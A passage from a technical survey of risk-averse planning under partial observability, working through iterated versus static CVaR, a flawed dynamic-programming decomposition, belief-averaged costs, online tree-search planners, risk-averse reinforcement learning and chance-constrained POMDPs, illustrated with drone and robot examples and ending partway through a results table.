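Iterated CVaR differs from static CVaR and is often much more pessimistic. For example, if each of two independent steps has a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and no loss otherwise, the total loss is 2 with probability 0.01 and 1 with probability 0.18. At α = 0.1, the static CVaR is therefore (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1. In the iterated calculation, the second step alone has a CVaR of 1, because the worst 10% of its outcomes all have a loss of 1. The first step adds another 1 for the same reason. The iterated CVaR is therefore 2, the worst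 possible total, which occurs in one mission in a hundred.

The gap widens as missions get longer. Over ten such steps, the mean cost is 1 and the static CVaR is about 2.8, but the iterated CVaR is 10, a cost that occurs once in ten billion missions. In general, iterating CVaR over $H$ random steps at level α can be as cautious as static CVaR at level $\alpha^H$. A designer who reuses an α of 0.05 from a one-step problem may therefore get a policy so cautious that the drone rarely takes off.

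Iterated CVaR can be lower than static CVaR, so it is not an upper limit on the average cost of the worst 10% of missions. Suppose the forecast is normal on 90% of days, when a flight costs 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. On the other 10% of days the forecast is bad and the flight always costs 4. At α = 0.1 the static CVaR is 6.7, because the worst tenth of all days consists of 4.5% that cost 10 and 5.5% that cost 4. Iterated CVaR first assigns a value of 5 to normal days and 4 to bad days, then averages the worst tenth of these values, which gives 5. An inspector also cannot check iterated CVaR from a list of total costs, which was one of the attractions of static CVaR.

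Another remedy keeps the static measure but does not recalculate it along the way. The planner finds the best $w$ before take-off, and the agent then minimises the expected overrun above that $w$, given what it has spent so far. With $w$ fixed, this is an ordinary expected-utility problem, so the plan is consistent. In their overview, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cover both the approach that applies the risk measure recursively and the one that applies it to the total and extends the state.

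If the operator is accountable for the total cost of the mission, the static measure with a fixed $w$ is the right one. But it makes the drone take more risk after a bad start, because once the allowance is used up, every further unit of cost counts equally and the drone behaves as if it were risk-neutral. An operator who must be able to defend each decision given what was at stake at that moment may prefer iterated CVaR with a larger α.

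### A shortcut that turned out to be wrong

For several years there seemed to be a more elegant way to optimise static CVaR. In the headwind example, a level of 0.05 for the whole mission became a level of 0.5 for the flights that met a headwind. This is a case of a general rule. In terms of costs, with $p(s')$ the probability of the next state $s'$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\xi} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \xi(s')\, \text{CVaR}_{\alpha \xi(s')}(Z \mid s')$$

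One can picture an adversary who multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor $\xi(s')$. No factor may exceed 1/α, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. The agent's risk level in the next state is then $\alpha\xi(s')$. In the example, the adversary multiplies the probability of a headwind by 10 and the probability of a free first leg by 0.

Chow and colleagues used this rule to build a planner in the 2015 paper that also linked CVaR to model error. The planner tracks the current risk level instead of the accumulated cost. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can cover the range with a grid, while accumulated costs have no natural bounds. A single calculation also seemed to provide the best policy for every initial α. Many later methods adopted the idea.

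*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the planner can give wrong answers however fine the grid. Its counterexample has a single decision, described here in costs, with 100 added to each so that none is negative. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first, it can choose a safe action that costs 100 or a risky one that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. In the second, its only action costs 90. At α = 0.5, the safe action gives a CVaR of 100, since the worst half of the outcomes are those in the first state. The risky action gives (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114. The best achievable value is therefore 100, but the planner returns 96.

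The error comes from the order of moves. The rule holds for a fixed policy, which the adversary knows when choosing the factors. Chow and colleagues put the agent's choice inside the sum, so the agent picks its action after the adversary has chosen. If the adversary puts all the weight on the first state, the risk level there rises to 1, and the agent can answer with the risky action, whose average cost is 60. The adversary therefore does best by putting 60% of the weight on the first state, which gives 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. The two actions in the first state then look equally good, although the risky one actually leads to 114. A real agent never sees an adversary's factors and has to settle on one action for the first state.

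Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the method can understate a policy's true CVaR but never overstate it, so its errors always make a policy look safer than it is. They also showed that no repair can deliver the promised single policy for all risk levels. In a three-action version of the counterexample, agents that start at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all arrive in the same state with a current risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

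Hau and colleagues list several algorithms that inherit the flaw and mention an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. The flaw also affects problems with hidden states, because a belief MDP is an MDP. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, still credit the 2015 method with formal error guarantees. Their own estimates do not depend on that method, because they simulate complete missions under a given policy and take the CVaR of the simulated totals.

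The rule above is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level, and the link between CVaR and model error still holds. Hau and colleagues prove that a similar split works for VaR, for both optimisation and evaluation. Methods that track the accumulated cost also still find the policy with the lowest static CVaR, although they are slower and each run handles only one α.

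### Averaging away the danger

All these methods require a choice of which costs go into the risk measure. Pariente and Indelman use the belief-averaged cost $c(b,a)$ in both their paper on faster evaluation and their paper on iterated CVaR. Averaging over the belief makes no difference to a risk-neutral planner, but it removes part of the risk before a risk-averse planner applies the risk measure.

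In the two-route example, suppose the downdraught is part of the hidden state, with probability 2%, and nothing the drone can observe before the crossing reveals it. The belief is then the same on every flight, so the short route's expected cost under that belief is always 7, and its CVaR is 7 at every α. A planner using these definitions therefore takes the short route however small α is, even though the CVaR of the costs in the actual states is 45 at α = 0.05. Its risk aversion applies only to what it will come to believe, so it is risk-neutral about anything it can't find out in time.

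This follows from the definitions, and it also applies to the algorithms because they compute each immediate cost as a weighted average over particles. Pariente and Indelman do not discuss the effect in their paper on iterated CVaR, but the warning about averages in their paper on the CVaR of the immediate cost applies here. Applying CVaR to the cost within the belief, as the latter paper's title suggests, would give the short route its score of 45.

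Averaging the cost over the belief simplifies planning. An agent always knows its own belief, so it can compute the averaged cost, and the running total is never hidden. This is the simpler case of Bäuerle and Rieder, in which the planner needs only the belief and one number. If the planner uses the costs of the true states instead, it needs the whole joint distribution of the hidden state and the running total.

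Whether the averaging does harm depends on when the agent learns the cost of an action. In an example from Pariente and Indelman, a trading program's state consists of current asset prices, and its reward is the percentage gain on the portfolio. A program that observes those prices can calculate its gains and losses as they occur, so there is little to average away. In another example, a robot chooses between a path with a cost of about 2 and a path through an obstacle with a cost of about 200. The robot is nearly certain where the obstacle is, and comparing the mean costs would be enough to choose the right path. Averaging does harm when there is a small chance of a large loss that the agent cannot see coming, which is usually why people want a risk-averse planner.

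The timing of a cost can also change the measured risk. Suppose the designer assigns a cost of 5 to the crossing and another 100 one step later if the operator's system has registered the drone's crash. By then the belief is certain, so averaging over it leaves the cost unchanged. The total now has a CVaR of 45 at α = 0.05, although the drone, the weather and the sum of the costs are the same as before. A designer who wants to keep averaged costs can therefore protect against their main defect by charging for harm only after the agent has observed it. This does not work for harm that nobody observes within the planning horizon.

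A more general way to test a given policy is to sample a true state, simulate it through the whole mission while the agent acts on its belief, and add up the costs incurred in the true state. The CVaR of these totals across runs is the static CVaR the operator cares about, whichever objective the planner used.

### When free information looks harmful

Imagine that the drone can switch on a sensor, at no cost, that detects a downdraught without error before the drone chooses its route. It would then take the long route on the 2% of flights with a downdraught and the short one on the rest. It would never crash, and its average cost would fall from 7 to 5.1. The following table compares the best score without the sensor and with it, for four objectives at α = 0.04 or θ = 0.05:

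| Objective | Without the sensor | With the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 7 | 5.1 |
| Entropic risk, true-state costs | 10 | 5.1 |
| CVaR, true-state costs | 10 | 7.5 |
| CVaR, costs averaged over the belief | 7 | 7.5 |

The planner in the last row would leave the sensor off. Without the sensor, it treats the short route as a certain cost of 7, because it averages over the crash risk. With the sensor, the drone never crashes, but the planner now takes into account that the cost could be either 5 or 10, and the worst 4% of flights average 7.5. The two options tie at α = 0.05, and the planner leaves the sensor off for every smaller α. Static and iterated CVaR give the same result here because only one piece of news arrives before the drone acts.

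Iterated CVaR can also penalise information when it uses the costs of the true states instead of averaging them, because each new piece of news brings another application of CVaR. Suppose a flight ends in a loss of 100 only if there are both a downdraught and a gust, which are independent and each have a probability of 10%. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the flight is 0.01 × 100/0.1 = 10. Now suppose the drone hears about the downdraught first but is already committed to its route. If there is one, the chance of a loss is 10% and the CVaR is 100. Since this happens 10% of the time, the iterated CVaR before the news is also 100. This is ten times the original value, although the flight and its risks are the same, and the planner would accept an extra loss of up to 90 to avoid the report.

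With static CVaR on true-state costs, free information can hurt the agent only if it replans. An agent that follows its original plan can always ignore the information, so receiving it cannot raise the agent's CVaR. An agent that recomputes CVaR after receiving the information may react in a way that looks bad by the CVaR computed at the start. The drone that filed its route the evening before had this problem, which is an instance of Wakker's result on independence.

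The safe objectives are therefore those that amount to an expected utility of the true total cost. They include the expected cost itself, entropic risk, and static CVaR with a threshold $w$ that the agent keeps fixed throughout. Free information cannot hurt an agent that uses any of these. It can hurt under entropic risk if the designer averages costs over the belief first. In the example, an agent using that version would also leave the sensor off at a very high θ, above about 1.3.

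An objective that makes observation seem risky is a practical problem for an agent with a hidden state, because much of the value of a POMDP planner comes from observing again before acting. The fault may be hard to notice, since a drone that leaves its sensor off because of its objective looks just like one that is saving power. A designer can test for it in simulation by giving the agent a perfect sensor, with no penalty for using it, and checking whether the agent ever leaves it unused.

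## How do planners find a low-risk action in time?

A risk-averse objective ranks policies, but the agent still has to find a good one, and it may have only seconds to choose its next action. Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* that ordinary POMDPs are undecidable over an infinite horizon, that risk-averse ones are too, and that an optimal policy may need infinite memory. The difficulty carries over because expected cost is a special case of CVaR, with α = 1. Practical methods look for a good policy of a restricted kind, or plan only a few steps ahead.

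### Small controllers computed in advance

Ahmadi and colleagues restrict the agent's memory by using a *finite-state controller*, which consists of a few memory states and a table of probabilities. When the agent is in memory state $g$ and receives observation $o$, it draws its next action $a$ and its next memory state $g'$ from the distribution $\omega(g', a \mid g, o)$. The agent doesn't have to maintain a belief or search for actions during the mission, because all the hard computation takes place beforehand.

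Once the probabilities are fixed, the true state and the memory state together form an ordinary Markov chain. A grid of 100 cells and two memory states give 200 combinations, and the algorithm computes the iterated CVaR of future costs from each. It then searches, one memory state at a time, for new probabilities that lower this risk by the largest possible margin, whatever the true state is. This search is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably. For CVaR it is a linear program, as Ahmadi and colleagues proved in 2021, because the previous step has already fixed the amount $w$ in the CVaR formula. The condition printed in both papers has the sign for rewards, so a programmer working with costs has to reverse the sign.

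When the algorithm can no longer improve any memory state, it simulates one step ahead from the beliefs at which it is stuck. If a different action would lower the risk there, it adds a memory state that takes this action. It stops when adding states no longer helps or when the controller reaches a size limit. The result may be only a local optimum.

In the 2019 test, a robot with two memory states crossed a 10 × 10 grid with 15 obstacles, and its sensor detected only whether the cell ahead held an obstacle. To imitate errors in the map, Ahmadi and colleagues randomly moved obstacles and the target to neighbouring cells. In 100 such runs, a nearly risk-neutral controller (α = 0.9) failed 43 times, while a cautious one (α = 0.1) failed 3 times but took longer routes. The 2021 paper allowed six memory states. On a grid of the same size, controllers that minimised expected cost failed in 15%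 of runs, and those that minimised CVaR at α = 0.2 failed in 4%. On a 20 × 20 grid, the rates were 37% and 16%. Since the maps in these tests differed from the ones used for planning, the results are mainly evidence that CVaR protects against a wrong model.

Computing the cautious controller for the larger grid took 7.6 seconds per iteration for up to 100 iterations, or at most about 13 minutes. That is acceptable before a mission, but a drone that discovers a new fire front cannot wait that long.

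The method also underestimates the risk that comes from the agent's uncertainty about the initial state. It computes the risk from each possible state as if the agent knew that state, then averages the results over the initial belief. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a hidden defect that will cost 100 whatever the agent does. At α = 0.1 the CVaR of this cost is 100, but the method gives 10, because it averages a risk of 100 in the state with the defect, weighted by 10%, and a risk of zero in the state without it.

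### Looking ahead with iterated CVaR

In their paper on iterated CVaR, Pariente and Indelman adapt three existing online planners to a risk-averse objective. The simplest of them, sparse sampling, evaluates each available action as follows:

1. Pick a particle at random from the current belief, simulate the action from it and note the resulting observation.
2. Update all the particles with that action and observation. The result is one possible next belief, or *successor*. Repeat this $N_b$ times.
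3. Estimate the value of each successor in the same way, one step deeper, until the planning horizon.
4. Take the CVaR of the successors' values, multiply it by the discount factor and add the action's average immediate cost.

The planner then chooses the action with the lowest total. Suppose action A has an immediate cost of 1 and five successors with values of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 30, and action B has an immediate cost of 3 and successors with values of 12, 12, 13, 13 and 14. Without discounting, a risk-neutral planner scores A at 11 and B at 15.8, so it chooses A. At α = 0.4, only the worst two successors count, so A scores 1 + 18 = 19 and B scores 3 + 13.5 = 16.5, and the planner chooses B.

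One formula in the paper would reverse this result because it computes the sample CVaR as the mean of the smallest values, which is right for rewards but wrong for costs. With that formula, A would score 5.5 and B 15, and the planner would favour the gamble even more strongly than a risk-neutral planner would. The definition just before it correctly averages the largest values.

The other two planners, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, use Monte Carlo tree search. POMCPOW sends one simulated state at a time down the tree, while PFT-DPW sends a set of particles. Both handle continuous observations through *progressive widening*, adding new observation branches slowly as the number of simulations grows. Pariente and Indelman had to change how these planners explore and how they estimate the remaining cost.

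Tree search favours seldom-tried actions by subtracting a bonus from their estimated cost. The usual bonus is $c\sqrt{\ln N / n}$ for an action tried $n$ times in a belief visited $N$ times. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which concerns averages where every sample has equal weight. CVaR depends mostly on the worst fraction α of the samples, so the same number of simulations gives less information. The new rule chooses the action with the lowest value of

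$$V(b,a) - c\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha n}\,\ln \frac{N^d - 1}{\delta\,(N-1)}}$$

where $d$ is the number of steps left and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05, ten steps left and 1,000 visits, this bonus is almost ten times the usual one.

The paper's experiments also set $c$ to ten times the range of one-step costs. After 1,000 visits divided evenly among eight actions, the bonus for each action is about 23 times that range. Over ten steps, the total costs of two actions can differ by at most about ten times the range. The bonus therefore outweighs any evidence about the actions, so the planner divides its simulations almost evenly among them and loses the main advantage of tree search. A smaller $c$ would restore that advantage.

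Ordinary tree search also saves time with *rollouts*. When a simulation reaches a new belief, the planner plays out the remaining steps with random or very simple choices and adds the resulting cost to a running average for each action on the path. Updating an average requires only the old average and the number of samples, but updating a CVaR requires the whole list of values, since a new value can change which of them belong to the worst fraction. Pariente and Indelman therefore drop rollouts and continue each simulation through the tree to the full planning depth, recomputing the CVaR of each action on the way back up. As a result, many deep branches contain a single sample. The CVaR of one sample is its value, so the estimate reflects little of the risk in such a branch until the planner has returned to it many times.

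### What the benchmark results show

Pariente and Indelman tested the tree-search planners on two standard problems. In LaserTag, a robot with eight noisy range readings chases an opponent around a grid that contains dangerous areas. In LightDark, a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles and can measure its position accurately only near beacons. Each planner had 4 seconds per step and played 200 episodes of each problem. The estimated iterated CVaR at α = 0.1 was:

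| Planner | LaserTag | LightDark |
|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW, risk-neutral | 15.06 | 25.73 |
| POMCPOW, iterated CVaR | 12.47 | 16.72 |
| PFT-DPW, risk-neutral | 26.04 | 37.68 |
| PFT-DPW, iterated CVaR | 16.33 | 18.52 |

The risk-averse versions reduced iterated CVaR by between 17% and 51%. These differences are well outside the margins of error, but the estimates are a rough substitute for CVaR at α = 0.1. They used five sampled successors per action and looked three steps ahead. The worst 10% of five samples is half a sample, so the estimate at each step is the worst of the five, and there is a 59% chance that none of the five comes from the true worst 10%. The comparison between the two versions of each planner is still fair, because both were scored the same way.

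Neither the table of results nor the appendix gives the average cost. The risk-averse planners may have worked as intended, accepting a higher average cost in return for fewer bad outcomes. Or they may have planned better in general, with lower costs in good and bad episodes alike. The changes to exploration and rollouts could produce that improvement under any objective. Running the modified planners at α = 1, where they minimise expected cost, would help separate the two explanations.

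The settings also limited how well the planners could account for rare dangers. Each belief had 20 particles, so a danger with a 1% chance of being present would be missing from 82% of beliefs. In LightDark, the planners used a discount factor of 0.5. The penalty for hitting an obstacle is 30, but four steps ahead it is discounted to less than the fuel cost of a single move, which is 2. The progressive widening settings for LightDark allow only about eleven observation branches per action. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of eleven values is close to the highest of them, so in this problem the method plans for nearly the worst case in a small sample.

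### How large could the error be?

Pariente and Indelman also prove a limit on the error of their estimates. For a given policy with $d$ steps to go and one-step costs that vary by at most $\Delta R$, the estimate understates the iterated CVaR, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

$$\gamma\,\Delta R\,\left(\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \frac{d-k}{\alpha^k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{5}{\alpha N_b}\,\ln\frac{3\,(N_b^d-1)}{\delta\,(N_b-1)}}$$

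With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05, three steps and five successors, the sum is 3 + 20 + 100 = 123 and the square root is about 8.7, so without discounting the limit is more than 1,000 times the one-step range. The total cost over three steps can vary by only about three times that range, so the limit is uninformative. Reducing the limit to the one-step range would take roughly 30 million successors for every action at every belief in the tree. For the ten-step horizon the planners used in the tests, the sum alone exceeds 1.2 billion.

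Worst-case limits like this are usually far larger than the errors in practice. The theorem shows that the estimate converges to the right value as the number of samples grows, and Pariente and Indelman based the form of their exploration bonus on it. But it doesn't guarantee that a planner with 4 seconds per step is accurate.

Much of the looseness comes from a step in the proof that allows an error in the successors' values to grow by a factor of 1/α each time the planner takes a CVaR. But CVaR is monotone and translation invariant, so if the planner underestimates every successor by at most 1 unit, it underestimates their CVaR by at most 1 unit too. This argument reduces the sum from 123 to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the required number of successors from about 30 million to about 46,000. That is still far too many for a tree search in flight, since the number of beliefs multiplies at each step,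 but the error bound no longer grows exponentially with the horizon.

The theorem also does not show how close the estimate is to the iterated CVaR of the original POMDP. Its limit compares the estimate with the exact iterated CVaR of the particle approximation, and Lim and colleagues' result connects that approximation to the original POMDP only for expected return.

### Ruling out actions with a cheaper sensor model

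In their paper on faster evaluation, Pariente and Indelman estimate the static CVaR of the total cost of a given policy or action sequence. This requires many simulated missions but no branching tree. The sensor model takes much of the computation, because every belief update needs the probability of the simulated observation for each particle. The method replaces the accurate sensor model with a simpler one and calculates how far the result can be from the true CVaR. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022) had earlier derived such limits for VaR in *Simplified Risk-aware Decision Making with Belief-dependent Rewards in Partially Observable Domains*. Their method saved time by using fewer samples to represent the belief or compute the reward.

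Let $X$ be the total cost under the accurate model and $Y$ the total cost under the cheap one. Suppose that for every cost level, the two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of staying at or below it, and that no cost exceeds $b$. If $\varepsilon < \alpha$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\, b + \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) \text{CVaR}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}(Y)$$

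To calculate an upper limit on an action's risk, a planner assumes that a fraction ε of missions that look harmless in the simplified model end in the highest possible cost. These missions fill part of the tail, and the worst missions in the simplified model fill the rest. For the lower limit, the planner assumes that the worst fraction ε of missions in the simplified model never happens and averages the cost of the next worst fraction α. The planner can safely discard an action if its lower limit is above another action's upper limit.

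For the two routes to the lookout point, suppose the cheap model gives the costs used so far: always 10 on the long route, and 5 with a 2% chance of 105 on the short one. If no flight can cost more than 105, the limits at α = 0.05 are:

| ε | CVaR of the short route | CVaR of the long route | Can the planner discard the short route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.005 | 35 to 55 | 10 to 19.5 | Yes |
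| 0.01 | 25 to 65 | 10 to 29 | No |
| 0.02 | 5 to 85 | 10 to 48 | No |
| 0.05 | 5 to 105 | 10 to 105 | No |

An error of one percentage point is enough to make the ranges overlap. A tighter bound on the highest possible cost can help. If the operator knows that the long route never costs more than 20, that route's upper limit at ε = 0.01 is 12, and the planner can still discard the short route. Once ε reaches α, the upper limit equals the highest possible cost, because the simplified model's errors could account for the whole tail.

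The planner cannot measure ε during the mission without running the computationally demanding model it is meant to avoid. Pariente and Indelman therefore compare the two sensor models beforehand, at 100 sampled states with 2,000 simulated observations each. During planning, the planner weights these differences by how likely the agent is to pass near each state and adds them up over the steps of the mission. The estimate of ε therefore grows with the horizon wherever the two models differ. It is also twice as large as necessary, because Pariente and Indelman integrate the absolute difference between the two observation densities, while the probability of any event can differ by at most half of that integral.

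In experiments, evaluating the CVaR limits with the simple sensor model was 20.89 times as fast as with the accurate one in a version of LightDark, 8.87 times as fast in Laser Tag and 7.62 times as fast in Push, where a robot moves an object to a target. In each problem, the limits separated a safe sequence of actions from a dangerous one. The speedup depends on how complicated the accurate model is. In these experiments, the accurate model was a mixture of between 290 and 7,000 bell curves for each reading, and the simple model was a single bell curve. In LightDark, the mixture was itself an approximation of that single curve. The method is more useful when a sensor model has to be slow to evaluate in order to be accurate. It saves no time if simulating the agent's movement takes longer than evaluating the sensor model.

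The estimated values of ε were between 0.20 and 0.53, and the main tests used α = 0.5, which is only mildly risk-averse. At α = 0.1, ε was larger than α in all three problems, and in Laser Tag it was larger even than 0.5. In such cases the method uses the highest total cost among its 600 simulated missions as the upper limit, instead of the highest possible cost. This keeps the limits apart but weakens the guarantee. The probability that a limit is correct is at least

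$$(1-\delta)\left(\frac{N}{N+1} - \varepsilon\right)$$

for $N$ simulated missions. With δ = 0.05, this comes to about 76% for the smallest reported ε and 44% for the largest.

The tests at α = 0.1 also provide little evidence about rare disasters. In LightDark, ε for the dangerous sequence was 0.38, and using only 600 missions adds another 0.05. The lower limit therefore leaves out the worst 43% of outcomes and averages the cost of the next 10%, which gives roughly the median cost. The method discards the dangerous sequence only if this near-median cost is higher than the highest cost found for the safe one. In that case, a planner that compared average costs would almost certainly discard it too.

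Detecting a rare danger would require a much smaller ε and many more simulated missions. Even if the simplified sensor model were perfect, the method would need about 15,000 missions at α = 0.01 before the upper limit fell below the highest possible cost. With 600 missions, a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 55% chance of not appearing in the sample. The method is therefore most useful for quickly removing clearly bad options before a slower, more accurate evaluation compares the rest.

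### Learning a cautious policy beforehand

Planners need a policy to evaluate before they can use the speedup or the limits. One source is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation. Training can take hours or days, but the finished neural network returns an action almost instantly. As one of their test cases, Pariente and Indelman used a network trained on 2,500 simulated episodes of LightDark with BetaZero, a method that combines learning with tree search. The sensor model that needs less computation made evaluating the network's CVaR about five times as fast, and the limits at α = 0.1 correctly showed that the network's policy was less risky than the dangerous sequence.

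This network learned to minimise expected cost, so CVaR served only to check the finished policy. Its input also reduced the belief to four numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the position in each of two directions. The network therefore cannot distinguish a belief spread evenly over an area from one split between two distant places.

A program can also train a network to have a low CVaR. The standard approach, *policy gradient*, adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ a little after each batch of episodes. For continuous costs, the direction in which CVaR changes is

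$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, E\big[(Z - w)^+\, \nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(\text{episode})\big]$$

where $w$ is the VaR under the current policy. Episodes that cost less than $w$ contribute nothing. At α = 0.05, a batch of 400 episodes therefore yields only 20 from which the network can learn.

Besides being slow, this can prevent the network from learning at all. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem "blindness to success". For example, a drone might crash on 90% of its early training flights, at a cost of 105 each, and happen to find the long route on the other 10%. The worst 5% of flights are all crashes with the same cost, so the VaR is 105, no flight exceeds it, and the gradient is zero. The training method discards every flight that used the long route, so the drone doesn't learn from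 its successes.

Greenberg and colleagues begin training with all episodes and lower α gradually, so that the network learns how to succeed before it learns to be cautious. They also simulate difficult conditions more often than these occur naturally, and give those episodes less weight to compensate. This produced safer policies in tests on maze navigation, driving and the allocation of computing resources, including in cases where the standard method failed completely.

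Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) propose a different remedy in *Return Capping*. In terms of costs, they keep every episode but raise any cost below a chosen threshold to that threshold. If the threshold is the VaR of the best policy, minimising the average of these adjusted costs gives the same policy as minimising CVaR. With a threshold of 10, the drone's crashes still count as 105 and its flights on the long route as 10, so training can steer the network towards the long route from the start. Nobody knows the right threshold before training, so the program has to estimate it along the way.

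Static CVaR causes the same complications when a network learns the policy. The network may need the accumulated cost as an input, which BetaZero's four inputs don't include. An operator who wants to change α between missions should train several networks.

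## When is a hard limit on danger better than a risk-averse objective?

A planner that minimises CVaR or entropic risk still puts fuel, time and crashes on one scale, so a large enough saving can pay for some extra danger. Safety rules often take another form. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, observe that requirements in aviation and finance often state a target probability of failure. A *chance constraint* builds such a target into a POMDP. The designer lists the failures that matter in a set $F$ and chooses a limit Δ. The planner then looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those for which

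$$P(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t) \le \Delta$$

A hard limit avoids the need to tune a penalty for crashes. Such tuning often makes a policy too reckless or too timid, according to *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (2019). *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) proves that, without discounting and as the penalty grows to infinity, the optimal policy is also the one with the lowest probability of failure. A chance constraint suits an operator who accepts some risk but wants to fix the amount.

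### The probability of failing during a mission

To check the limit, a planner needs the *execution risk*, the probability that a policy fails at some point from the current belief onwards. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO\**, derived it for problems with hidden states. If $r(b)$ is the probability that the current state is already a failure, then

$$er(b) = r(b) + \big(1 - r(b)\big) \sum_z P(z \mid \tilde b, a)\; er(b'_z)$$

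Here $\tilde b$ is the *safe belief*, which the planner computes by removing the failure states from $b$ and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Updating the safe belief with action $a$ and observation $z$ gives $b'_z$. The agent has either failed already, or it has survived so far and may fail later.

Suppose 10% of drones have a cracked rotor, a cracked rotor has a 50% chance of breaking on each leg, and the mission has two legs. The risk on the first leg is 5%. A drone that survives is less likely to have a crack, so the belief that it has one falls to 5.3% and the risk on the second leg is 2.6%. The execution risk is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.026, or about 7.5%. A planner that kept the belief at 10% after the first leg would get 9.75%. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete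 Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, warn that an analysis may overestimate the probability of staying safe if it wrongly assumes that the controller knows the state.

Santana and colleagues' algorithm, RAO\*, searches forward from the initial belief and uses optimistic estimates of performance and risk for the unexplored parts of the tree. If even the optimistic risk estimate for a branch exceeds the limit, the algorithm can discard that branch without losing a valid policy. The two test problems were restoring a power supply and planning for autonomous science agents.

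The optimistic estimates become a problem when the search has to stop early, as it usually does in online planning. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a risk limit of 2/3 and two equally likely branches. RAO\* has explored only one branch, where the chosen action fails half the time. It treats the other as risk-free, so it estimates the total risk as 1/4. But failure is certain in the unexplored branch, so the true risk is 3/4, which is above the limit.

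The RAO\* search may take too long to finish. *Vulcan* (2018) points out that in the worst case it has to go through every possible policy. No exact method can be fast in general unless P = NP, because chance-constrained planning is NP-hard even with two time steps and a fully visible state. The proof in the 2019 approximability paper starts from the knapsack problem. The limit caps the total risk, and the planner has to decide in which situations to take it. For a fixed, short horizon, the same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that comes as close to the best policy as the user wants.

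RAO\* also considers only deterministic policies, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that these can be arbitrarily worse on average than randomised ones. With a limit of 1%, the drone from the earlier examples can't always take the short route over the ridge, where it crashes on 2% of flights. If it takes that route only when a coin lands heads, it crashes on 1% of flights and meets the limit. But each flight over the ridge is still just as dangerous, and few operators would want to justify the coin toss after a crash.

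A limit that applies only at take-off can also allow a policy that ignores warnings during the flight. If a warning light comes on during 1% of flights, a policy that ignores the light and crashes every time it comes on still meets a limit of 1%. One remedy is to impose the limit again at later beliefs, as a NASA JPL project does for a rover that must not run out of charge before it has finished its science and left the shadow. The project's future work includes a demonstration on a robot.

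Zhitnikov and Indelman go further in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) and require every possible future belief to be safe enough. In their example, three observations are equally likely, and the probability of being safe is 10% after the first and 100% after each of the other two. The average is 70%, so the plan meets an ordinary constraint of at least 70%, even though the agent has a 90% chance of being unsafe after the first observation.

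The ordinary constraint reasonably becomes harder to meet as the horizon grows, since a longer mission has more chances to fail. Zhitnikov and Indelman also object to this, but a limit of 1% at each step would allow a 63% chance of failure over 100 steps if the risks are independent.

A limit is also guaranteed only at the moments when the planner checks it. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) compares a planner that enforces the limit continuously with one that checks it at separate time steps. The second planner often broke the limit between steps, and always did in the most constrained of the four environments.

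### Learning to predict failure

ConstrainedZero replaces most of the search for failures with a neural network. It extends BetaZero, which combines learning and tree search as described in the previous section. For each belief, the network estimates the future reward, the most promising actions and the probability of failing later. During the search, the planner combines the immediate failure probability $p$ with the network's estimate $p'$ for the next belief as $p + \delta(1-p)p'$, where $\delta$ weights future failures. The formula assumes that failing now and failing later are independent, but a persistent hidden fault such as a cracked rotor can violate this assumption. If $\delta$ is below 1, the formula also counts only part of the later risk.

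The planner adjusts the limit during planning. At each belief, the threshold starts at the target Δ₀. It rises by η(1 − Δ₀), where η is a step size, when a simulated action's estimated risk exceeds it, and otherwise falls by ηΔ₀. For a target of 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall, so the two balance when 1% of simulated actions exceed the threshold, which is not the same as 1% of missions failing. The planner never uses a threshold below the target, and it keeps the threshold within the range of the estimated risks so that at least one action always qualifies. If every action has an estimated risk of at least 30%, it will therefore accept 30% or more. The limit is then no longer hard, though an agent that must act has little choice. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptation may lead to deviations from the target.

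They tested the method on a version of LightDark in which the agent must stop near a target, on an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, and on the underground storage of carbon dioxide, where any leak is a failure. Over 100 runs of each, the failure rates were:

| Problem | Limit | ConstrainedZero | Fixed threshold | Search without the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | 1% | 66% | 1% |
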